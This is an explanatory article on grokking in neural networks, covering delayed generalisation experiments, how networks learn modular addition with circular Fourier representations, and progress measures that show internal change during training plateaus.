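# Grokking: how long training changes what neural networks represent

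## What grokking is

In grokking, also called delayed generalisation, a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly but keeps failing on new examples of the same task. After a long stretch of further training on the same data, it begins to get the new examples right too. A team at OpenAI reported this in January 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic tables. They took the name from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so thorough that the observer merges with the thing observed. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the discovery was partly luck, because the team member in charge of a training run went on vacation and forgot to stop it.

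*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) divides a typical run into a memorisation phase, a plateau on which nothing visible changes, and a generalisation phase in which performance on new examples suddenly improves. The plateau is puzzling because training works by reducing the error on the training examples, and that error is already close to zero by then.

### The basic terms, on a small table

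A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. When the inputs are symbols, each symbol is called a token, and the network takes in each token as a learned list of numbers, its embedding. Layer by layer, the network multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The pattern of numbers that encodes an input at any point in the network is called a representation. The network then gives every possible answer a raw score, its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The network's answer is the most probable one.

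The weights start at random values. At each training step, a procedure called the optimiser takes a batch of examples with known answers and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. When there is a fixed list of possible answers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.5 on the right answer gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples for which the network gives the right answer the highest probability. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples, which may take one step or many.

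Modular addition is a convenient example. Its totals start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. There are 25 possible addition problems modulo 5, and the table below leaves 12 of the answers blank.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
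| **4** | 4 | ? | ? | 2 | ? |

The 13 visible sums are the training data. The 12 blanks are the test data (many papers say validation data), which the optimiser never uses. The network has to fill in the blanks. This is harder for it than for the reader, because it receives the five numbers as unrelated symbols, with nothing to show that 3 is next to 2.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a table of this size to distinguish two ways of fitting the data. A lookup table can store 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 but have no coherent answer for 2 + 4, whereas a network that computes the rule answers 1. The lookup table is a memorising solution, meaning weights that give the right answer only on training examples, and the rule is a generalising solution. Both can have zero training loss, so it is impossible to tell from the training data alone which one a network has reached.

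A network has overfitted when it does much better on its training data than on test data. Regularisation is the general name for several remedies. The one that matters most for grokking is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. This favours solutions with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

### The experiment of 2022

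Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used twelve kinds of table in *Grokking*. Nine use arithmetic modulo 97, including addition, subtraction, division and polynomials such as x² + xy + y². The other three combine permutations, the 120 possible orderings of five objects. The researchers trained a tiny transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. In each run, they trained it on a randomly chosen part of the table and tested it on the rest.

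Their best-known run trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because division by zero is undefined, so the training set had 4,656. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, an epoch takes about nine steps, so the optimiser went through the same examples about 100,000 times after the network had fitted them.

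For that run, the researchers switched off weight decay and allowed ten times their normal number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay. On the permutation task, it more than halved the data that networks needed, compared with most of the other settings they tried.

How long the wait lasts depends heavily on how much of the table is visible. Power and colleagues measured this on products of permutations, taking the median of seven runs at each size. Fitting the training data took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps whatever the share. But with 25 to 30% of the table visible, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts in a row would multiply that time by between five and eight. Within a range of sizes, having less data delayed the final accuracy of 100% but did not lower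 it, whereas in most machine learning less data worsens the final result. With larger shares of the table, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

The networks never generalised on the table for x³ + xy² + y within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the entries visible. Fitting the data was evidently easy for networks of this size. When the researchers scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations, training accuracy still reached 100%, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a network has found a rule.

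Under standard practice, researchers would have stopped the division run early. As a network trains, its loss on test data usually falls alongside the training loss for a while and then begins to rise. Quanta Magazine explains that researchers typically stop at that point, because they expect further training to leave performance on new examples unchanged or make it worse. In the division run, the test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000, a clear signal to stop. According to Power and colleagues, practitioners knew that test accuracy could improve slightly after the test loss stopped improving, and a second fall in test loss had been recorded but was considered unusual. Practitioners had not seen test accuracy climb from chance level to perfect.

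### Two times and a threshold

Let F be the first training step at which training accuracy reaches some high threshold, and G the first step at which test accuracy does. A run groks if G comes long after F, and the grokking delay is G − F steps. Zhao uses the ratio G/F instead, which suits delays that span several powers of ten.

The accuracy threshold and the delay that counts as "long after" are both arbitrary, and papers define them differently. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) sets the threshold at 99% for both training and test accuracy. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 99% for training and 98% for test accuracy, and accepts any delay between the two as long enough. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% test accuracy at three consecutive measurements, because accuracy can repeatedly rise above and fall below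 the threshold at high learning rates (large adjustments per step).

Two other schemes sort every run into one of four classes. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, give each run 100,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy. If training and test accuracy both pass 90% less than 1,000 steps apart, they call it comprehension; if the gap is larger, they call it grokking. If only training accuracy passes 90%, they call it memorisation, and if neither does, confusion. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) keeps the four names but requires 95% accuracy at the end of training. A run that meets this threshold in both training and test accuracy counts as grokking if its test accuracy was below 50% when its training accuracy reached 95%, and as comprehension otherwise.

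Suppose a network fits its data at step 500, when its test accuracy is 30%, and that test accuracy passes 90% at step 1,400 and ends near 100%. Under the first scheme this is comprehension, because the gap is only 900 steps, but under the second it is grokking. If test accuracy is instead already 60% when the network fits its data, and takes another 20,000 steps to pass 90%, the run is grokking under the first scheme and comprehension under the second. Liu and colleagues would classify the famous division run as memorisation rather than grokking, because its test accuracy was still poor at step 100,000, the last step they allow.

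As this last case suggests, researchers can observe that a network has grokked, but no choice of threshold lets them observe that it never will. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) notes that the opposite of grokking is hard to define formally because nobody can train for an infinite number of steps. A report that a network did not grok therefore always means that it did not grok within the training budget.

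A threshold can also rule out an example that researchers treat as established. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network's final test accuracy was only about 80%, below every threshold mentioned so far.

### Accuracy or loss

Whether to measure accuracy or loss matters more than whether to set the accuracy threshold at 95% or 99%. Accuracy can stay flat while a model improves a great deal, because a question counts as correct only once the right answer is the most probable one. In an example from Zhao, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, but accuracy stays at zero because some wrong answer remains slightly more probable.

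In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained the simplest kind of network, a single linear layer, to reproduce the outputs of a second linear layer with fixed random weights. They counted an output as correct when its error fell below a small tolerance. The task has no hidden structure to discover and requires nothing resembling insight. Training loss and test loss both fall smoothly from the first step. The test loss falls more slowly because the optimiser uses only the training examples, and a finite sample covers some directions of the input space poorly.

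The size of the gap depends on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For r below 1, late in training, the test loss exceeds the training loss by a factor of about

1 / (1 − √r)².

The factor is about 2 with ten examples per dimension (r = 0.1) and about 380 with barely more examples than dimensions (r = 0.9). In the second case, the training loss falls below the tolerance long before the test loss does, and the two accuracy curves look like textbook grokking, although nothing in particular happens inside the network when either loss crosses it. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy".

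This probably does not explain the division run by itself. In the linear model the test loss never rises, but in the division run it rose for most of the first 100,000 steps before it came down, and a slower descent alone cannot produce that. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) therefore distinguishes "grokking in accuracy", a late, sharp rise in test accuracy, from "grokking in loss", in which the training loss drops first and the test loss falls only later.

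The linear model does show that an accuracy curve is weak evidence about what happens inside a network. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats high training accuracy, the learning of a useful feature and high test accuracy as distinct events, and warns that similar curves can have different causes. An accuracy curve shows whether a network answers new cases correctly. Researchers need to measure the network's interior to learn whether its structure has changed, and whether that structure matches anything in the world behind the data.

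### Double descent, model size and slow learning

Double descent is the phenomenon most similar to grokking. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after deliberately mislabelling 20% of the training pictures. As training went on, test error fell, rose around the point where the network could just fit its data, and then fell a second time. They found the same pattern when they compared networks of increasing size after equally long training. A grokking network typically stays near chance on new examples until long after it fits its training data, whereas the CIFAR-10 network already generalised to some extent during the first fall in error, before it fit the data.

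Power and colleagues thought grokking and double descent might be distinct because the second descent in test loss came long after the network had fit the training data, in some runs tens of thousands of epochs later, and because they saw no dip in accuracy. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, dispute the second observation. They repeated the modular division experiment and found a small bump in test accuracy. Early on, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which lifts test accuracy slightly above chance. Memorisation then pushes accuracy on the remaining entries below chance, and the main improvement comes much later. They think both phenomena arise when a network learns fast patterns that generalise badly before slow patterns that generalise well.

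They may be right about the common cause, but the two names would still describe different curves, which arise under different conditions. When Chou and colleagues removed the wrong labels from their own example of double descent over training time, the effect disappeared, while the division run needed no wrong labels. Wrong labels don't fully distinguish the two, however, since Nakkiran and colleagues also report peaks in test error without mislabelling when they vary the size of the network.

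Researchers call an ability emergent when larger language models pass a test on which small ones may score at chance. This is a comparison between models of different sizes, whereas grokking occurs during the training of a single network. Davies and colleagues trained transformers of increasing width on modular division for 400,000 steps each and plotted final accuracy against width. The narrower networks fit the training data without generalising, while the wider ones also generalised, and the paper coins the term "model-wise grokking" for this result. But each point on the plot is a different network at the end of its training, so the plot shows no delay in time and is not grokking as defined above. Size can still affect whether a delay occurs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* looks for the smallest network in which all ten repetitions of a run show one. Emergent abilities do share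 grokking's measurement problem, since a pass mark can make a smooth improvement across model sizes look like a jump.

Ordinary slow learning is the easiest case to rule out if the training curve was recorded. In slow learning, training and test accuracy are both still low, whereas in grokking the network has learned the training examples long before test accuracy rises. Power and colleagues mention an earlier algorithmic task, from Neelakantan and others in 2015, whose learning curve has the same late jump. They set it aside because the jump reflects an optimisation problem, meaning trouble learning the task at all, rather than a gap between performance on training examples and on new ones.

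Grokking appears during training past a perfect fit, which means continuing to update a network on the same data after its training accuracy is near 100%. Overtraining means training a language model on more text than is compute-optimal for its size. The compute-optimal amount is the one that would give the lowest loss for the computing power spent. Overtraining need not involve repeated data or a perfect fit.

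## The circular method networks learn for modular addition

Researchers understand the inner workings of grokked networks best for modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it computes the answers. The network places every number on several circles, adds two numbers by adding their angles, and gives the highest logit to the number at the resulting angle. The circles are not in the training data, which contain only equations between arbitrary symbols.

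A clock does the same thing modulo 12. Turning the hour hand forward from 10 by five hours' worth of angle brings it to 3. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, therefore call the method the Clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues call it Fourier multiplication. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, "Fourier" refers to the sines and cosines at several frequencies, and "multiplication" refers to multiplying sines and cosines, which is required to add the angles.

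### Adding numbers by adding angles

Let P be the modulus and k a whole number, called the frequency. The method places each number a on a circle of radius 1 at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/P. Angles are in radians, so 2π is a full turn. With k = 1, the numbers lie around the circle in their usual order. With k = 2, each step covers twice the angle, so counting from 0 to P goes around the circle twice. Adding P to a number adds k full turns and leaves its point unchanged, so reducing modulo P needs no separate calculation.

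A network can store the point for a as its two coordinates, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). This step is easy because every number has its own learned embedding, which the optimiser can set to any values.

The network then needs the coordinates of a + b, and ordinary trigonometry supplies them. Rotating the circle by an angle α carries the point (1, 0) to (cos α, sin α) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin α, cos α). The point at angle β is cos β · (1, 0) + sin β · (0, 1), so the same rotation carries it to

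cos β · (cos α, sin α) + sin β · (−sin α, cos α).

The rotated point lies at the angle α + β. Its first coordinate is therefore

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and its second coordinate is

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

To add a and b, the network needs these two formulas with α = w_k a and β = w_k b.

Finally, the network has to score every candidate answer c. It does so by rotating the point for a + b backwards by the angle of c and checking how close it lands to zero. Since cos(−x) = cos x and sin(−x) = −sin x, the cosine formula becomes

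cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c).

For a prime modulus such as 113, this cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over a few frequencies.

The scoring step can use fixed weights in the network's last layer, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants for any given c. The formulas for a + b require more than fixed weights, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

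### 3 + 5 modulo 7

Take P = 7 and k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and the number 5 has coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas for the sum give

cosine: (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sine: (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78.

The point (0.62, 0.78) is at 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1, and 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. The seven candidates score as follows.

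| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 1** | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| **k = 2** | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| **Sum** | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 1, scores highest, but 0 and 2 score only 0.38 less because they are next to it on the circle. On the circle for k = 2, the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5, while 0 and 2 are further away. Different wrong answers score well on each circle, so adding the scores widens the right answer's lead to 1.60. Doubling the scores for k = 1 would widen it to only 0.75. If the scores were logits, adding the second frequency would raise the probability of the right answer from 31% to 59%.

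Adding k = 3 gives the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5. There are no more frequencies to add, since k = 4 produces the same cosines as k = 3.

### Why several frequencies help

A single circle separates the right answer from wrong ones less well as the modulus grows. With 113 numbers, neighbours are 3.2 degrees apart, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, whichever frequency the network uses. Nanda and colleagues give an example of how combining frequencies helps. A candidate that differs from the right answer by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. A candidate that differs by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but about −0.65 at a third, k = 52. Their network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

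McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, calculated how many frequencies are enough. Draw m of them at random and count them equally. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For P = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead above 0.4. The right-hand side depends on the modulus only through its logarithm, so doubling the modulus adds about 0.6. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies they found also grew roughly logarithmically. Networks that rely on a single frequency were rare and appeared at the edge of the range of training settings the researchers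 searched.

### The network and its multiplications

The full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The network gives its answer at the equals sign. Training ran for 40,000 epochs with weight decay set to 1, and each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. The network fitted its training data early and reached nearly 100% test accuracy after around 10,000 epochs. The analysis below covers only the finished network.

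In the transformer's single layer, four attention heads first copy information from the tokens a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the tokens. Then 512 neurons each take a weighted sum of the information at that position and replace it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. After this layer, a final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits.

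Both parts contribute to the multiplication. In each head, the proportion of attention that goes to a is close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The head multiplies this proportion by the embeddings it copies, which are also made of waves, and the formulas for a + b require products of waves. Two of the heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The proportions of the other two heads add up to 1 for every input, so their waves cancel, and together they only amplify the embeddings at all five frequencies.

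ReLU neurons only replace negative sums with zero, so it is less obvious how they multiply. A curved function applied to a sum contains a product, as squaring shows: (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this in a simpler network without attention, trained on the complete addition table modulo 23. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x² but fell to chance, about 4%, with x or x³. ReLU is the average of x and |x|, and the symmetric part, |x|, evidently provides the multiplication, as x² would.

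A single neuron multiplies inaccurately. According to He and colleagues, its contribution to the logits contains the wanted cosine, which peaks at a + b, and unwanted waves whose position depends on the neuron's phase, the angle at which its own wave starts. Neurons of the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted waves cancel when the last layer adds them up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters. In their network, the neurons cover all 11 frequencies that exist modulo 23. In the idealised version they analyse mathematically, the logits are flat except for a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks would be at 6 and 3.

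### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues began with the embeddings. Each of the embedding's 128 coordinates has one value for each of the 113 input numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites these 113 values as a sum of waves and gives the size of each wave. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and a list of random values would contain all of them in similar amounts. The network's embeddings contain only six in any noticeable amount, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

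The final matrix, which maps 512 neurons to 113 logits, is just as regular. Its rank, the number of independent directions it uses, could be as high as 113, but a rank-10 matrix approximates it with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. The ten directions are a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. So only ten combinations of the neurons' outputs have much influence on the answer.

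The researchers then calculated what those ten combinations compute for every pair of inputs. For the cosine at k = 14, the result was approximately

44.6 cos(w₁₄ a) cos(w₁₄ b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄ a) sin(w₁₄ b).

The formula for cos(w_k(a + b)) requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the coefficients here nearly meet that requirement. A single multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in each of the ten combinations. This is the strongest evidence in the weights because it shows an intermediate result of the algorithm where the last layer would need it.

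Most individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency, together with their products, explain over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The other 79 fall short of that threshold. The 44 neurons that belong to k = 14 affect the logits only through the sine and cosine at that frequency.

### Deleting and replacing parts

A formula can describe the activity inside a network even if the network doesn't use that formula to produce its answers. To check for this, Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of the trained network, a technique called ablation, and measured the loss again.

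| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) parts of the neurons' outputs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, cos(w_k(a + b − c)) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
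| Keep only the ten directions that the final matrix reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability produces a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than blind guessing without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the unmodified network. The researchers also removed the 56 frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the others did not.

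Several of the replacements cut the loss by at least half, but the improvement is tiny because the original loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer. The replacements are useful mainly because they show that the discarded parts were not helping.

The result held when Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points. Each network used three or four key frequencies, though the selection differed. Deleting those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while deleting everything else lowered it. The fit was sometimes looser in other set-ups. For a network trained on 80% of the table, which used only two key frequencies, the sum of cosines explained 64% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer can also use the method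 for modular multiplication, by using discrete logarithms to turn it into addition.

### What a periodic pattern alone would not have shown

The embeddings alone would have been weak evidence for the method Nanda and colleagues described. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how language models trained on ordinary text represent the numbers from 0 to 999, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model. They then tested whether a simple linear classifier could identify a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It did no better than chance on those of an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10. The same waves appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs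 in the text.

This is because a wave of period 10 guarantees only that the average embedding differs between some of the last digits. Individual numbers may be scattered so widely around those averages that the groups for different last digits overlap completely.

A neat circle doesn't prove that a model is doing arithmetic either. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) examines the names of the months. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and this regularity is enough to arrange their embeddings in a circle, without the model having to add months together.

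Fu and colleagues list the work of Nanda and colleagues among the studies that inferred modular structure from a spectrum of waves. This seems only partly fair, because Nanda and colleagues describe the periodicity as suggestive and base their case on the ten combinations and the ablations, to which the objection does not apply. Later researchers have required similar evidence. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports sparse waves in all the weights of a recurrent network, but treats the algorithm as established only after finding cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) in the last layer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control to the ablations by keeping or removing the same number of randomly chosen frequencies.

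The evidence therefore supports the fairly strong conclusion that the network trained on addition modulo 113 represents its inputs as positions on circles, computes the position of their sum, and depends on that position for its answers. The circles also match the structure of the arithmetic, because numbers modulo 113 form a closed cycle.

There is less evidence about how the network carries out the multiplication. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons but not how the neurons compute one from the other. This matters because Zhong and colleagues found networks that start from the same circles but combine them by a different procedure, the "pizza" of their title. A good fit to the logits doesn't show which procedure a network uses. When Yip and colleagues fitted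 both formulas to the logits of a pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. They traced the clock formula's better fit to weaker waves at twice each neuron's main frequency, which compensate where the pizza procedure fails and so make its output resemble a clock's.

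## What changes inside the network, and when

The evidence about the network that adds modulo 113 comes from its final weights, so it doesn't show when the circles formed. The accuracy curve doesn't show this either, because test accuracy barely moves for thousands of epochs. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated two of their ablations throughout training and used the results as progress measures, which are quantities that depend on the weights and change steadily while accuracy is still flat. They found that the circular method forms well before test accuracy rises.

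### Restricted loss and excluded loss

To calculate the restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues write the logits as a sum of waves in a and b. They keep only the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, then compute the loss. If the restricted loss is low, the circular method can answer correctly on its own.

The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples after only the key frequencies are deleted. If it is low, the network can answer those examples without the circular method, so it has memorised them. This works because a memorising solution should be spread thinly over all 56 frequencies, so deleting five has little effect on it.

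### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases according to how these losses move.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test loss** | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| **Restricted loss** | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| **Excluded loss** | falls | rises | levels off |

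In the middle phase, the network changes how it answers the training examples, even though training loss and test loss both stay flat for 8,000 epochs. The rise in excluded loss shows this change. The network gives the same answers as before, but it relies less on memory and more on the circles. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during this phase and then sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorising solution, for reasons the next section explains.

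The sudden rise in test accuracy comes during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorising solution. On a training example, that solution raises the logit of the right answer. On a new example, whose answer it hasn't memorised, it adds arbitrary amounts to every logit. Suppose the circular method puts the right answer's logit 2 above every other, and the arbitrary amounts range from −3 to 3. With 112 wrong answers, at least one is very likely to overtake the right one. Test accuracy stays low until the circular method's lead grows or the noise shrinks.

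Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated both measurements on 29 small transformers that learned addition modulo 97. They aligned the runs at the onset of grokking, which they define as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before onset, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before. At 3,000 steps before onset, test accuracy was only 16%, but the restricted loss had already fallen to 2.09, compared with 4.57 for blind guessing among 97 answers. The excluded loss had reached 4.8, so without the key frequencies these networks did slightly worse than blind guessing, even on examples they had fitted thousands of steps earlier.

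In these runs the phases overlap more than the table suggests, since test accuracy had already risen a good deal when the excluded loss was halfway through its rise. For modular addition, He and colleagues also describe three stages of grokking, with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the final network doesn't need. The order of events seems better established than the exact boundaries between phases.

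Nanda and colleagues could compute both losses only after they had identified the key frequencies in the finished network, and the method applies to a single task. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Steady progress or random search

Another possible explanation for a long plateau with a sudden jump at the end is that, once the training loss is near zero, the weights wander at random among the settings that fit the training data until they reach one that generalises. Bertolotti and Cazzola call this the stumbling-in-the-dark hypothesis. The best evidence against it comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task that looks as if only random search could solve it.

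The task is sparse parity. Each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network isn't told which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. The product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even when two of the three bits are correct, so a learner can't tell from the error rate that it is getting closer.

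Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, and almost all of them stayed near chance for a long time before improving abruptly. Several observations don't fit random search:

- A random search sometimes gets lucky early. In a million trials, the researchers saw no success near the start of training.
- The time to success depended heavily on the network's starting weights, and much less on which random examples the network then received.
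- A wider network should finish a random search sooner, because it runs more searches in parallel. Beyond a certain width, extra neurons stopped helping.
- Blind search over the weights would take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. On small problems, the number grew only as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

They also found that the network instead begins to distinguish the bits that matter from those that don't at the first training step. In an example with five bits, two of which matter, a single ReLU neuron starts with all five weights at 1, and the loss is minus the product of the label and the neuron's output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, one training step raises each of the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 1/16. The direction of the step separates the two groups even though the neuron can't represent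 the rule by itself and its error rate is not yet informative.

The difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as the problem grows, so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Training accumulates the difference step by step, and the error rate falls only once the relevant weights stand out clearly from the rest. Barak and colleagues proved that, when k is at least 3, an idealised network has an error of 49% or more for almost all of the time before it succeeds. They measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew steadily during the plateau, and its growth on parity differed visibly from its growth on meaningless labels.

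Most of these experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise, and their plateaus were, strictly speaking, slow learning rather than grokking. Barak and colleagues reliably observed grokking with small fixed training sets and weight decay, but they present those experiments as preliminary. Their work shows that an abrupt jump doesn't require a random search. The evidence that a grokking network also makes steady progress during its plateau comes more from the restricted and excluded losses.

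### Signals that come before the jump

Other researchers have looked for progress measures that don't require a fully decoded circuit. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses the representations in the layer just before the logits. Call all the inputs with the same answer a class. The measure is the ratio

(mean squared distance between the centres of different classes) / (mean squared distance of inputs from the centre of their own class),

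which Golwala calculates on test examples. It is high when the classes form tight clusters that are far apart. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 about 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%. The size of the weights fell clearly only about 450 steps after that point. In a single run on permutations the gap was much larger, with the ratio crossing its threshold at step 5,400 and test accuracy at step 20,200.

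Part of this lead comes from the choice of thresholds. In five further runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the signal ranged from 7% to 99%, so in some runs it must already have been rising when the signal appeared. The lead also disappeared when Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the table. Golwala then cut weight decay for 500 steps as soon as the signal appeared, and the average grokking step rose from about 5,600 to about 16,300. This is good evidence that weight decay matters at this stage, but not that class separation causes generalisation, because the intervention changed weight decay and not the separation.

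An earlier version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) described agreement among neurons as a causal precursor of grokking, based on an experiment that varied only weight decay. The current version withdraws that claim and addresses the narrower question of how much the apparent timing depends on how a researcher analyzes the network. Sivasankar trained 60 transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. For each neuron in one layer, the method averages the output over all inputs with the same answer and finds the strongest wave in those averages. It then scores how many neurons share the same wave.

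Waves depend on the order in which the answers are listed. Ordering the answers by their discrete logarithms makes multiplication behave like addition. With this order, the score reached a fixed threshold earlier than with the natural order or random orders in 59 of the 60 networks. For the moduli 59 and 97, 35 of the 39 networks that reached the threshold did so during the plateau. For 113, only 12 of 20 did so, and in 7 the structure became visible at or after grokking. A flat internal measure can therefore mean either that nothing has formed yet or that the researcher is using the wrong coordinates.

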